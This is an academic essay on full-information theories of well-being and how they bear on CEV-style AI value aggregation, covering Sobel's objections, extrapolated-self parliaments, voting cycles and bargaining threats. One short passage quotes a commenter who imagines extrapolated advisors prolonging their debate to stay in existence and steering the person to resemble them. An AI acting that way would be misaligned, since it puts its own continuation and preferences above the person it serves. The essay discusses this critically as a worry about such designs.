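The reply assumes that A+ now counts death as a loss. If he measures A's life from his own level but leaves death at 0, raising A to 100 also scores 0 and only ties with death. Raising A to 90 scores −22.5, so A+ would still rather see A dead. The reply works if death scores −225, but then A+ already prefers A's present life to death.

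Uplift may also be impossible. Describing A+ doesn't raise anyone's intelligence. An AI might work out what an improved Fred would want by calculation alone, and that wouldn't give it a safe way to change the living Fred's brain. Railton asks A+ what he would want if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. If no one in those circumstances can turn A into A+, wanting it for him is useless, and we still don't know whether A+ thinks A's present life is worth living.

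If an AI could raise A to A+'s level, uplift would be one of A's real options, and A+ could consider it without ignoring A's circumstances. But he would also have to ask whether uplift was good for A or only looked good from A+'s position. A man who loves suspense would lose it when he learned how every match would end. A+ may not see that as a loss, because he has already lost his own taste for suspense. If he recommends uplift for that reason, he is still measuring A against himself, though his conclusion is less harsh. Uplift is also dangerous for the man who never wants to decline. Once he has reached A+'s level, going back to the mind he was content with would count as a decline, and he would want to die.

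Smaller improvements avoid most of these problems. The logic course in Chappell's example also raises A up, but it starts from what A can do now, and A can judge the result for himself before going further.

Shmi, another participant in the 2012 discussion, proposed fixing the criteria in advance. A person might choose a weighted average of longevity, happiness, having children and influence on the world, score each simulated life by it, and then pick an acceptable life from the ten best. Shmi thought that the better-off-dead verdict came from a feedback loop, in which experience changes the standard that someone uses to evaluate experience. Fixed criteria break the loop, so A+ cannot develop contempt for A's pleasures, but they also prevent him from correcting A's standards. A further commenter pointed out that someone on a drug might think that drinking bleach was a great idea, and that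 we would want his idealized self to disagree. Someone who could already state exactly what he valued would not need an idealized self. Shmi did allow people to adjust their criteria as they went along, but each adjustment could let experience change the standard again.

Several commenters thought that Sobel's idealized self was too human, since an AI might approximate what someone would want without creating an enhanced person who could feel superior or despair at the thought of an ordinary life. This is a fair point about CEV, but it doesn't help Railton, whose A+ is by definition a transformed human being. A less human advisor might still not be on A's side. One commenter imagined extrapolated advisors who prolonged their debate to stay in existence, pushed the original person to become more like them, or decided that he was no concern of theirs and made his life as amusing as possible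 to watch. Shemmer raises a similar worry about Railton's account. If A+ wanted leisure for himself and hard work for A, we should conclude that A+ had a perverse wish to see A suffer, not that hard work was good for A.

Railton relied on A+'s deep identification with A to prevent this kind of indifference or malice. But that identification also makes A+ imagine A's life as something that has happened to *him*. An A+ who felt no connection to A would not dread falling to A's condition, but he would also have no particular reason to care about A. Chappell's supposition, that A+ has always been A, offers a way to keep the concern without the dread, provided that A+ can suppose this thoroughly enough to lose the feelings that come from being A+.

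crazy88 and Muehlhauser had suggested letting several extrapolated versions of a person vote, and they admitted that this might leave the better-off-dead objection as strong as before. The members of such a parliament could disagree about a great deal, but if they all live far above A's level, they may all make the same mistake about him.

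## Whether A+ can know what each possible life is like

Even if A+ felt no contempt for ordinary lives, he would have to know what they were like before he could say which was best for A. A might become a monk, a sailor or a teacher, and just thirty yes-or-no decisions would give him more than a billion possible futures. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being", Sobel argued that no one could know what all of A's possible lives would be like, and concluded that the whole approach was "unworkable". Sobel reprinted the paper in his 2016 collection *From Valuing to Value*, and Bramble, in a review of the book, considers Sobel's argument the most serious objection to subjectivism of the past thirty years.

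### The argument in steps

Sobel's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How good a life would be for A depends on where A+ would rank it among the lives open to A.
2. A+'s ranking can settle this only if he accurately appreciates what each of those lives would be like for A.
3. There are some lives that only a person who has lived them can appreciate accurately.
4. So A+ must have lived those lives.
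5. If he remembers one life while living the next, the memory can change the next life so much that he no longer experiences it as A would.
6. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he has to get all his memories back before he can compare them. He then judges every life from a standpoint that he had in none of them, and he may judge wrongly.
7. So no single mind can hold an accurate view of all the lives open to A, and there is no A+ whose ranking could settle what is good for him.

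The argument depends mainly on the claims that we can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can make us unable to experience another without bias. Sobel can still admit that many comparisons are easy. Nobody has to live through a year of toothache to know that a year without it is better. But a theory that defines A's good by A+'s ranking also needs A+ to get the hard comparisons right, such as the one between the monk's life and the sailor's.

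### Learning about a life from a description

Railton gives A+ all the facts and full powers of imagination, but doesn't ask A+ to live A's possible lives. Sobel thinks this is not enough, because some experiences teach us things we could not have learned any other way. Philosophers often illustrate this with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color vision but has only ever seen black, white and gray. Many people think she learns something when she first sees red. If so, someone who had read everything about monasteries might also learn something by becoming a monk.

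We can accept this without believing in anything non-physical. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, adapts Railton's procedure to rank lives by how they feel from the inside. He allows that knowing what a life is like may just be having physical information represented in a special way. Even then, A+ could have all the information as a textbook would present it, but not in the form he needs to know what the life is like.

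A defender of Railton could reply that A+ learns what each life is like by imagining it exactly as it would be. But if he imagined losing a child so accurately that he knew what the grief was like, it would presumably affect him much as it affects a bereaved father. He would still be grieving when he imagined the next life, so we would still have the problem of one life changing how he experiences another.

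Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation defending a desire theory of well-being, denies that A+ has to know what a life is like in this sense. He thinks A+ could assess a life from facts about it, without taking the standpoint of the person living it. This is plausible for small pleasures. A mother can know that her son will love a film she would find dull, and want him to see it for that reason. Likewise, an A+ who had never tasted pineapple could know that A would ask for more.

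It is less clear that facts of this kind can settle the larger choices. A+ might know that A would love the monastery as a monk and the sea as a sailor, but he would still have to decide which life was better for A. If he decides by how much A would enjoy each life, he is no longer relying on his own informed preference. If he does rely on that preference, we can ask whether it would change if he knew what the two lives were like.

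### Living the lives one after another

Suppose, then, that A+ lives the lives in series and remembers each one as he goes. Many of A's possible lives include a first kiss, and part of what a first kiss is like is that nothing like it has happened before. If A+ reaches his fortieth life remembering thirty-nine first kisses, he can't find out what the fortieth would be like for A. Campbell gives the example of someone whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of Kennedy's assassination would have its real effect on A+ only the first time he heard it.

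A+ can't check his impression of a life by living it again, either. In "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good" (1995), Don Loeb objected that repetition changes how people react and, as Campbell reports, can make them bored, bitter or indifferent. Loeb also pointed out that learning enough to be fully informed would take many lifetimes. We could make the task easier by including only the science of A's own day, but then what was good for A would depend implausibly on when he lived.

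A milder version of this difficulty arises in taste tests. In "Subjectivism and Idealization", Sobel describes how a tester could find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best by having her cleanse her palate between flavors, making sure she is equally hungry for each, and changing the order in case toothpaste spoils the first one.

Changing the order of experiences doesn't help when A+ is comparing lives. Even if many copies of A+ each started with a different life, no copy would experience more than one life unaffected by the others, and comparing two lives requires a judge who knows both. crazy88 and Muehlhauser accept that the parliament of extrapolated selves they propose has this defect. No member has the experience to compare his own life with all the others, so he may overvalue or undervalue some part of it. They suggest that this could make the parliament fail as a definition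 of A's good, though an AI might still learn enough from it to serve A well.

Experience can also corrupt someone's judgment of the life he is living. The LessWrong discussion of Sobel's argument used the example of a heroin addict's enthusiasm for heroin. The addict knows what the drug is like and remembers life without it, so he seems as qualified as Mill's judges of pleasure. Few of us would trust his judgment, because the experience that informed him also gave him a craving.

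This example weakens the idea that living a life is what qualifies someone to judge it, but it doesn't save the full information account. If A+ has lived as an addict, he may carry the craving into his later lives and his final ranking. We could remove the craving first, but then we would have to decide, without an A+ to consult, which effects of experience are distortions and which are things A+ has learned.

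### Forgetting each life and then remembering them all

Sobel considers amnesia the most plausible way to give A+ the experience he needs. A+ lives one life from the inside, with no memory of any other, then forgets it before living the next, much as a taster cleanses the palate between ice creams. When he has lived them all, he regains his memories and compares the lives. Campbell likens each life to a dream that we take for reality while it lasts and remember vividly when we wake up. With this amnesia, each first kiss feels like his first, and A+ can repeat a life as often as he likes without getting bored.

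The problem arises when A+ regains his memories of the lives he has lived. Suppose the monk's life was good mainly because he was certain that God heard his prayers. A+ remembers this certainty, but he also remembers many lives in which he was sure that nobody was listening, and remembering the certainty doesn't restore it. He may look back on the monk with embarrassment or envy, neither of which the monk felt. Similarly, people who reread old love letters after a divorce may remember exactly what they felt and still be unable to judge those years as they would have at the time.

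Campbell answers by giving A+ a perfect memory of how each moment felt when it happened, whatever he came to think of it later. A+ would then remember how peaceful the monk felt, but that memory wouldn't determine how much he should value peace that depended on a belief he no longer holds. Sobel's objection is about this judgment of value, so better recall can't fully answer it.

Sobel also worries that the process might drive A+ mad. Some of A's possible lives presumably contain torture, bereavement or madness, and A+ would have to remember them all at once. Requiring A+ to be sane as well as informed and rational may not solve this, because, as crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out, anyone similar enough to A to set the standard for A's good might be driven mad by the process, and then no one would meet the requirement. Some readers think this treats an ideal judge too much like an ordinary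 human. We can imagine a mind strong enough to survive the process, but the more we strengthen it, the less reason we have to think of it as A's.

An AI might not have to put anyone through this. In his comment on the essay by crazy88 and Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky suggested that a construed volition could look over an abstract model of the lives a person might have, without forgetting any of them. He said the model should be abstract because simulating the lives in full detail might create people by accident. crazy88 and Muehlhauser have the same concern about their parliament. An abstract model avoids both the amnesia and the madness. However, a model of a life that nobody has lived is a kind of description, and Sobel denies that a description is enough to know what a life is like.

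### Whether someone so informed is still A

J. David Velleman raised a different difficulty in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), a paper that Campbell quotes. A real person can't know everything, so we would have to alter his mind considerably before he could, and there may be many ways to do that. We might give A an enormous memory, or an extraordinary talent for relearning things whenever he needed them. An A+ with the enormous memory would never stop remembering every injury he has suffered in every life, and might prefer the quiet of the monastery. An A+ with the talent for relearning would remember an injury only when he looked it up, and might prefer the sea. If so, there is no single answer to what A would want if he knew everything. We could specify which alteration to make, but we would need a reason for choosing it other than liking the result.

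In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), Connie Rosati asked whether such a judge would have any personality of his own. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains her argument by contrasting two choices. Choosing licorice over peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone choosing between becoming sympathetic and attentive to other people and living in "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no personality from which to prefer one to the other.

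If A+ keeps A's personality, he won't be able to fully appreciate some lives, but if he gives it up, we have little reason to treat his preferences as A's. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to vexing problems, but not that such an advisor is impossible.

Campbell agrees that nobody can, at the same moment, fully appreciate both a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. He replies that we can compare chocolate and strawberry without fully appreciating both at once. But the person who tastes chocolate and then strawberry has the same tastes throughout, and Rosati's point is that the sadist and the philanthropist have different tastes.

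A better reply is that some people do change this much without losing their personality, and can still compare their earlier and later lives. A man who was callous at twenty and kind at forty remembers both, and we don't doubt that he is the same man. But he compares them as a kind man. Had he changed in the other direction, he might have remembered his kindness as weakness. So the comparison depends on which personality a person ends up with.

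Rosati also argued that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal advisor needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, but the person herself may have none. Her advisor's wishes may then matter no more to her than the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would matter to a woman who hates chocolate.

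Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, discusses Rosati's related argument that the full information account identifies a person with her current motives and so leaves out her ideals about what kind of person to be. He replies that we can count those ideals among her motives. If the tactless friend wishes she were more considerate, she has a reason of her own to listen to an advisor who is. This reply is close to Yudkowsky's clause about being more the person one wishes one were, and it gives no such reason to someone who doesn't have that wish.

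### A rough ranking

Campbell thinks these critics demand more accuracy than anyone needs. In his version, A+ lives each life under amnesia and then compares the lives two at a time. The more satisfying life gets 2 points and the other gets 0. If A+ can't tell which was more satisfying, each gets 1. Suppose A+ can't rank X against Y, or Y against Z, but is sure that X was more satisfying than Z. X then scores 1 + 2 = 3, Y scores 1 + 1 = 2, and Z scores 1 + 0 = 1. The scores rank all three lives, although A+ was sure about only one comparison.

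This makes sense if all the lives lie on one scale. If three parcels feel about equally heavy, but we can tell that the first is heavier than the third, the second probably weighs something in between. But lives may also be hard to rank because they are good in different ways. Suppose that A+ can't choose between the monk's life and the sailor's, or between the monk's life and a slightly worse version of the sailor's, with more seasickness. He is sure only that the sailor's life is better with less seasickness. The better sailor's life scores 3, the monk's 2 and the seasick sailor's 1, so the better sailor's life ranks above the monk's only because a worse sailor's life was on the list. If we add a slightly worse monk's life that A+ can't rank against either sailor's, the better monk's life and the better sailor's tie at 4.

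Campbell can assume a single scale because his A+ ranks lives only by satisfaction, meaning how good they feel on the whole, and not by what A+ wants for A. These can differ. A might turn out to be most satisfied as a serial killer, and Campbell hopes that most of us would not want such a life for ourselves even if we knew this. Since how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life, he expects every properly informed A+ to give roughly the same ranking, however we construct him. That would answer both Velleman and Sobel's "too many voices" objection, that A's informed selves at different ages may disagree.

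But satisfaction is only part of what people want from their lives. Campbell describes Jackie, who is happy in her marriage and doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and thinks the woman's life is pitiable. Campbell measures only how well a life goes from the inside, so he accepts that Jackie's life so far is as good as it would have been with a faithful husband and the same feelings. Railton wanted an account of A's good as a whole, which presumably includes not being deceived if A would mind it as much as Jackie would.

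### Less than full information

We could instead ask A+ to know less. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, drops the requirement of full information altogether and holds that a person's well-being consists in getting what she actually desires. He doesn't accept that mistaken desires, like A's for the glass, or missing ones, like Sobel's for pineapple, are a reason to consult informed desires. He also suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms, which target full information.

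Norlin notes that Rosati might accept a theory on which a fully informed person knows everything she is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. In another review of *From Valuing to Value*, Elson thinks Williams's account of reasons is most promising if it requires less than ideal information.

Correcting one belief is enough in the case of the glass of bleach. It helps less when A is choosing between the monastery and the sea, because he may have no false beliefs about either. He could spend a few months trying each, but a little experience can be worse than none. After one calm summer on a ship, he would know more about sailing but might be more likely to make the wrong choice. A theorist who settles for limited information therefore has to say which information A needs and when A has enough. It would be circular to say that A has enough when he chooses the life that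 is better for him.

### Sobel's postscript

Sobel's 1994 argument is in tension with his later defense of informed desires. Sobel wants to judge subjectivism by weighing its advantages and disadvantages, so King (2019), in a review of *From Valuing to Value*, asks how much the early paper's negative conclusion should count against the view as a whole. Sobel partly answers this question in a postscript he added to the paper for the 2016 collection. Bramble reports that Sobel is no longer sure a subjectivist has to fit "so much experience and knowledge into a single consciousness".

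A+ could compare A's possible futures in pairs, without comparing every future with every other. Sobel mentioned this idea in a 1994 footnote but now finds it more promising. A thousand lives make 499,500 pairs, but if the lives are already ordered so that A+ prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and so on, 999 comparisons are enough to infer the rest.

The inference is safe only if the comparisons are consistent, and they may not be if a differently informed A+ makes each one. An A+ who has lived only as a monk and a sailor might prefer the monk's life. One who has lived only as a sailor and a teacher might prefer the sailor's, and one who has lived only as a teacher and a monk might prefer the teacher's. These preferences form a cycle. An A+ who knew all three lives might resolve it, but pairwise comparison was supposed to make him unnecessary. Pairwise comparison also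 doesn't resolve Rosati's difficulty, which arises with just two lives, one sympathetic and one obtuse. Bramble remains as pessimistic as Sobel originally was about building a reasonably detailed ranking this way, and says the postscript doesn't make clear why Sobel changed his mind.

Sobel's other suggestion is to score each life separately by how far it satisfies the preferences A would have within it, giving a number such as "74 percent satisfied". Sobel calls theories of this kind "isolatable", because we can find out how good a life is without comparing it with another, so A+ doesn't have to remember being both a monk and a sailor. But a percentage seems to favor people who want very little. A monk who wants only three things and gets them all scores 100, while a sailor who fulfills 74 of a hundred desires scores 74. We could give some desires more weight than others, but the weights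 would then need to be comparable across lives.

Scoring lives separately can also conflict with what the person prefers. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and will prefer being married if he doesn't. Suppose his married life would satisfy 60 percent of his desires and his unmarried life 50 percent. The married life scores higher, but once married he would prefer the unmarried one. Bykvist argues that a theory risks incoherence if it lets desires determine what is good for someone and preferences determine what is better for him.

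Bramble's own objection is that a person's preferences about how his life is going are too poorly informed to have authority unless he knows a lot about the other lives he might have led. A man who has never tasted pineapple has no unfulfilled desire for it, so his score doesn't fall if he never tries it. We could correct the score by asking what he would want if he knew what he was missing, but then we would need someone who knew what both lives were like.

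## How conflicting verdicts are combined, within a person and across people

Even if A+ could know what all of A's possible lives are like, there might be more than one A+. Suppose we give A full information when he is twenty, and he wants to spend his life at sea. If we give him the same information at sixty, he may wish he had spent it near his family. Sobel called this the problem of "too many voices". As crazy88 and Muehlhauser explain it, a person's outlook changes over time, so A has a series of idealized versions, some of which may give conflicting advice. If the order in which A learns things also affects what he ends up wanting, as Railton feared it might, he may have several idealized versions at every age.

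Some of these disagreements are harmless. The version from A's youth may want him to go to sea at twenty while the version from his old age wants him to stay at home at sixty, and A can do both. The two versions conflict only when they advise him about the same thing, such as whether to sell his house at forty or which life would be best overall.

According to crazy88 and Muehlhauser, choosing any one version of A to decide would look ad hoc. If we chose the version based on A as he is now, what is best for him over his whole life would change whenever his outlook did, even though this version may seem the natural choice because he is the one who has to act. The version from the end of his life, when he is eighty, say, may undervalue things he no longer has the energy to enjoy.

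Full information would remove disagreements between versions of A that come from ignorance. But two versions who both know exactly what seasickness and homesickness are like can still weigh them differently. As crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out, anyone who expects all the versions to agree has to argue for it.

### Why averaging needs a common scale

If we average the opinions of different versions of A, the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the version from A's youth scores a life at sea 10 and a life at home 0, while the version from his old age scores them 0 and 6. The sea has the higher average, 5 to 3. But the scores represent only what each version prefers and what risks he would take to get it, so we can double all the older version's scores without changing anything he would choose. Home then has the higher average, 6 to 5.

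We could fix the scale by giving each version's favorite life a score of 1 and his least favorite a score of 0. In this example that produces a tie, but the result then depends on which lives are on the list. Suppose we add a life in prison, which the younger version scores at −10 and the older one at −2. After rescaling, the younger version gives the sea 1 and home 0.5, and the older one gives the sea 0.25 and home 1. Home now wins by 1.5 to 1.25, even though neither version would choose prison.

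crazy88 and Muehlhauser compare this to the familiar difficulty of comparing one person's well-being with another's. A has one advantage over two strangers, because at sixty he can remember how badly he wanted to go to sea. But the man who decides how much that old longing should count is sixty, and he may be inclined to smile at it.

### Letting A choose his ideal self

The same problem can arise at a single moment in A's life. Full information removes some of A's options, such as a career he wanted only because he misunderstood it, and adds others he had never heard of and would love. He may end up with far more lives that would suit him than before, and several reasonable ways to fit his values together. If he cares about his family and about protecting forests, one fully informed version of him might become a forester and come home every evening, while another might give up family life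 to campaign against logging. Each may find the other's life baffling, though both started from A's values.

Among the idealized versions of A, we might favor the one that keeps the most of his present values. However, it isn't clear whether to count those values or weigh them by their strength and how long A has held them, and several versions might tie. It is also odd to give a version more authority for being closer to the actual A, when we idealized him because he was ignorant and confused. Yudkowsky does use his measure of distance to favor closeness, but mainly to avoid relying too heavily on an extrapolation that the present person couldn't understand.

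Another solution, modeled on trusteeship, is to imagine showing the actual A all his fully informed versions and asking which one he would trust to run his life. He then has reason to do whatever that version would want him to do. People already think a little like this when they turn down a well-paid job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it.

Although A was about to drink bleach, letting him make the final choice doesn't risk that sort of mistake, because every candidate he could pick knows about the bleach. Choosing for himself may also make him care about the verdict. He might reasonably not care if he learned that the forester had beaten the campaigner by a few points in an elaborate vote among hundreds of ideal selves.

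But A could still choose badly. He might pick the campaigner for being the better speaker, or because A quarreled with his brother that morning. We could try to prevent this by telling A more about the candidates and waiting until he is calm, but that amounts to idealizing him again, and there may be more than one way to do it.

### A parliament of extrapolated selves

crazy88 and Muehlhauser suggest combining the versions instead of choosing one. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed an imaginary parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. In their adaptation, an AI simulates many versions of A, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions become members of a parliament, where they vote on A's choices and make trades with one another.

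Suppose A is sixty and could spend his savings on a boat, a piano, both or neither. The parliament has three members, extrapolated from A at twenty, at forty and at sixty. The youngest longs for the boat, the middle one for the piano, and the oldest would rather keep the money. Each scores the thing he longs for at 9 and any other purchase at −2.

| What A buys | Version from 20 | Version from 40 | Version from 60 |
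|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat only | 9 | −2 | −2 |
| Piano only | −2 | 9 | −2 |
| Both | 7 | 7 | −4 |

If the versions vote on each purchase separately, the boat and the piano both lose by two votes to one. If the versions from twenty and forty agree to support each other's purchases, A buys both, and each of those two versions scores 7 instead of 0. One advantage over averaging is that this trade doesn't require a common scale, because each version only has to see that he gains by his own standards.

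The bargaining may not stop there. The version from sixty can offer to vote for the piano if the version from forty votes against the boat. Both accept, because the version from forty gets 9 instead of 7 and the version from sixty loses 2 instead of 4. The version from twenty is now at −2, so he proposes to the version from sixty that they vote down the piano too, which brings them both back to 0. A then has neither purchase, and the versions from twenty and forty have the same reason to trade as they had at the start.

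Each outcome in this cycle loses to another, so the result depends on when the bargaining ends and whether the members have to keep their promises. We could stop the cycle by making the first deal binding, but then the result might depend on who spoke first. We could also forbid deals and give each member ten votes to divide between the issues. If the version at age twenty puts all ten on the boat, the version at forty puts all ten on the piano, and the version at sixty casts five against each purchase, both pass by 10 to 5. This rule lets members concentrate on what matters to them. But it gives ten votes both to someone who hardly cares about any of the issues and to someone for whom everything is at stake, so it simply stipulates the common scale of preference strength that we couldn't find.

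Sobel made four objections to full information accounts, and crazy88 and Muehlhauser think the parliament avoids all but the better-off-dead objection. They argue that it avoids the objection about too many voices because it produces a single decision, and the two objections to the amnesia model because it uses no amnesia.

The claim about too many voices is the least secure of these. In the boat and piano examples, the same three members can reach different decisions under different rules. Choosing different members could also change the result. If we create a version for every year of A's life, his long middle age gets more seats than his youth. crazy88 and Muehlhauser add that if most of A's possible lives would drive him insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". We would need to test the versions for sanity before the parliament met to keep the mad ones out.

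Even so, they say they would know more about their own values if they could see how their parliaments voted. That seems right, particularly if they could also see how close the vote was. In a comment on their essay, Yudkowsky likewise saw the attraction of Bostrom's parliament as practical, because it sounds like something a computer could carry out, though not like the ultimate theory of value.

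### Lives that cannot be ranked

Perhaps the question of what is good for A has no single answer for the parliament to find. We don't expect a definition of baldness to classify every head, and we would be suspicious of one that drew a sharp line between two nearly identical heads. Similarly, if some well-informed versions of A recommend a life at sea and others a life at home, we could conclude that neither life is better for him.

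On this view, one life is better for A than another only if all his properly informed versions prefer it. They would presumably all prefer either of these lives to one in prison, so we can still rank many lives without voting or averaging. Incomparable lives need not be equally good. If the lives at sea and at home were exactly equal, a slightly higher wage at sea would make that life better. But the version who wants to stay at home would hardly change his mind for such a small raise, so the lives remain unranked.

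Requiring unanimity gives every version of A a veto. If even one sequence of facts would make A prefer prison to home, then under this rule prison would no longer be worse for him. We could ignore rare versions, but we would have to say how rare they must be, and a version produced only by an unusual sequence of facts may still have noticed something the others missed.

Railton's theory can allow ties when A's idealized versions disagree, but A still has to choose how to live, and an AI that manages his savings has to either buy the boat or leave the money where it is. The AI can treat the disagreement as a reason to leave the decision to A. CEV applies a similar policy to everyone.

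### What CEV counts as coherence

CEV requires strong agreement, which Yudkowsky called coherence. The volitions that agree must not be muddled or spread out on the point in question. Coherence grows as more people agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It shrinks as more people object, though a muddled objection counts for less. Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

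Yudkowsky says that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might yield to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%, which could not happen in a majority vote. Suppose 60% would mildly like loud music in the streets every night, though many of them would complain once they had it, and the music would keep another 10% awake. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but as an illustration we can give each person a weight between 0 and 1 for the strength and clarity of their wish. If the music lovers have a weight of 0.1 and the light sleepers 0.9, the totals are 60 × 0.1 = 6 in favor and 10 × 0.9 = 9 against.

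Arbital applies this to cruelty to animals. If a superintelligence could provide whatever people needed, most of them probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals, so a small group strongly opposed to cruelty should be able to prevent it. That group therefore doesn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals.

The weights again raise the problem of finding a common scale, this time between people. Someone who feels strongly about everything would count for more than someone calm, unless we corrected for temperament. A fanatic also has strong emotions and a settled philosophy, and his wishes may be clear. More knowledge might make him less fanatical, but if it didn't, he could outweigh several thoughtful people who saw both sides. The rule that blocking is easier than acting limits the damage, since he would find it easier to stop the music than to make everyone listen to hymns.

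Where people don't agree, the AI should mostly avoid intervening. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would agree on not being turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

Coherence protects a minority much less if the majority's wishes are also strong and clear. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might care about fairness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from the procedure. He called this "a real possibility". The programmers could still refuse to run such an AI.

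The AI must also know whose wishes to combine before it can look for agreement. Baum (2017) argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to find. The designers must decide at the start whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. Yudkowsky would begin with the humans who exist today and use their extrapolated volitions to decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. This makes the designers' choice revisable, but only by the people they first included. Yudkowsky acknowledged that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

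### Growing up together or negotiating afterwards

CEV is defined partly by what people would wish if they *had grown up farther together*, so before combining their wishes, the AI has to estimate how they would change one another through friendship, argument and example. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions "alone in a padded cell". He hoped CEV would include the social forces that make people nicer, but thought it might leave out other influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show.

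In a 2010 paper about CEV, Nick Tarleton described an alternative he called "Individual Extrapolated Volition followed by Negotiation". According to the passage crazy88 and Muehlhauser quote, the AI would extrapolate each person's preferences separately, by correcting factual mistakes and letting the person reflect. Once it had finished, the extrapolated people would negotiate a combined set of goals for the superintelligence.

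Suppose two neighbors have been fighting for years over a fence. If the AI extrapolates them separately, each may learn that the other has a fair claim to the land and still dislike him intensely. They then bargain and perhaps divide the land. If the AI extrapolates them together, they may become friends and stop caring where the fence is. But the more forceful neighbor might also wear the other down until he sincerely believes he never wanted the land.

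Extrapolating each person separately, as Tarleton proposes, makes it easier to tell whose wish is whose, because nobody can influence anyone else until the extrapolation is done. But it leaves out much of what we ordinarily call growing wiser, which people rarely do alone. Extrapolating people together includes this, but the AI then has to decide who meets whom, and billions of people can't all talk to one another. If different meetings would produce different wishes, Yudkowsky would count that as spread.

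He thought that a whole population might nevertheless be easier to predict than one person. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition without knowing whether Fred would. If each person independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, a population of 3,000 would be enough for that level of confidence. But people who grow up together don't make up their minds independently. If everyone copied a few early leaders, they might nearly all agree or nearly all disagree, and adding more people wouldn't make the outcome easier to predict.

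What people will accept in a negotiation depends on what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original parliament, each member had some chance of becoming dictator if there was no deal. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how dangerous this is. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and we score heaven at 1, nothing at all at 0 and hell at −100. Without a deal, an ordinary person's expected score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. That is worse than nothing, so the cruel 1% can demand the entire future in return for not hurting anyone, and the others gain by accepting.

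Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point. *Combining individual preference utility functions* instead suggests dropping preferences for other people's suffering before combining what people want. Harsanyi also excluded malicious preferences from his social total. The essay notes that the line may be hard to draw, since wanting higher status than your neighbors may be very close to wanting theirs to be lower. It proposes the rule as a compromise that people might reach in a moral parliament, rather than one the programmers impose. But if those negotiations started from a random dictator, the cruel 1% could already use their threat when members discussed the rule.

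That 1% has much less bargaining power under CEV's original rules. The AI does nothing without broad agreement, so nobody has to make concessions to them. But inaction also leaves existing dangers in place, and people who are comfortable now lose less by waiting.

Yudkowsky also considered acting on each person's volition separately, without combining them. He rejected this as a starting point because people could later move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not the reverse. Under an individual procedure, nobody would have the authority to correct a mistake in the programmers' rules for how individuals affect one another. He gave the example of a six-month-old baby, who has no wish to become an adult. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might turn him into something very strange. Yudkowsky suspected that most people would want to prevent this, but under an individual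 procedure their wishes wouldn't count. When a libertarian objected that a collective procedure might coerce people, Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong. But he said he wasn't sure enough of libertarianism to make the choice for everyone.

### Whether fully rational people would agree

All these methods matter less if people who knew more and reasoned better would want the same things. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that we have some reason to expect this convergence. He also held that people have normative reasons, which justify an action rather than merely explain it, only if this convergence would happen. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, describes the problem Smith was trying to solve. Moral statements seem to be objective and to motivate us, but motivation appears to depend on each person's own desires. If everyone's fully rational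 desires converged, moral claims could be objective and still connect with what each of us would want.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, rejects both of Smith's claims. He first distinguishes two senses in which desires can converge. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the world to be the same way, but only you want the cake for yourself. If we each want the larger slice for ourselves, our desires converge in the second sense, because we want the same kind of thing, each from our own position. Smith was looking for this second kind of convergence.

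Convergence in Smith's sense would not be enough for CEV. If full information made everyone want only his own pleasure, we would all have converged in that sense, but we might still fight over the last slice of cake. An AI has to find a state of the world that people agree on, as you and I do when we both want you to have the cake.

Smith treated tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so he did not expect reason to make everyone prefer beer to wine. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit a bar that sold good wine. Sobel thinks this works well for tastes but doubts that it works for ideals, and he uses a distinction from Gibbard to explain why. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is happy to eat it if he ever comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be cruel.

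Full convergence would therefore require rational people to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and to share the same ideals. Ideals need not be moral. Sobel mentions people who want to keep dressing fashionably even if they stop caring how they look. Such a person may not think that reason requires this of anyone, including himself, so it is hard to see why becoming more rational would make him give up the ideal.

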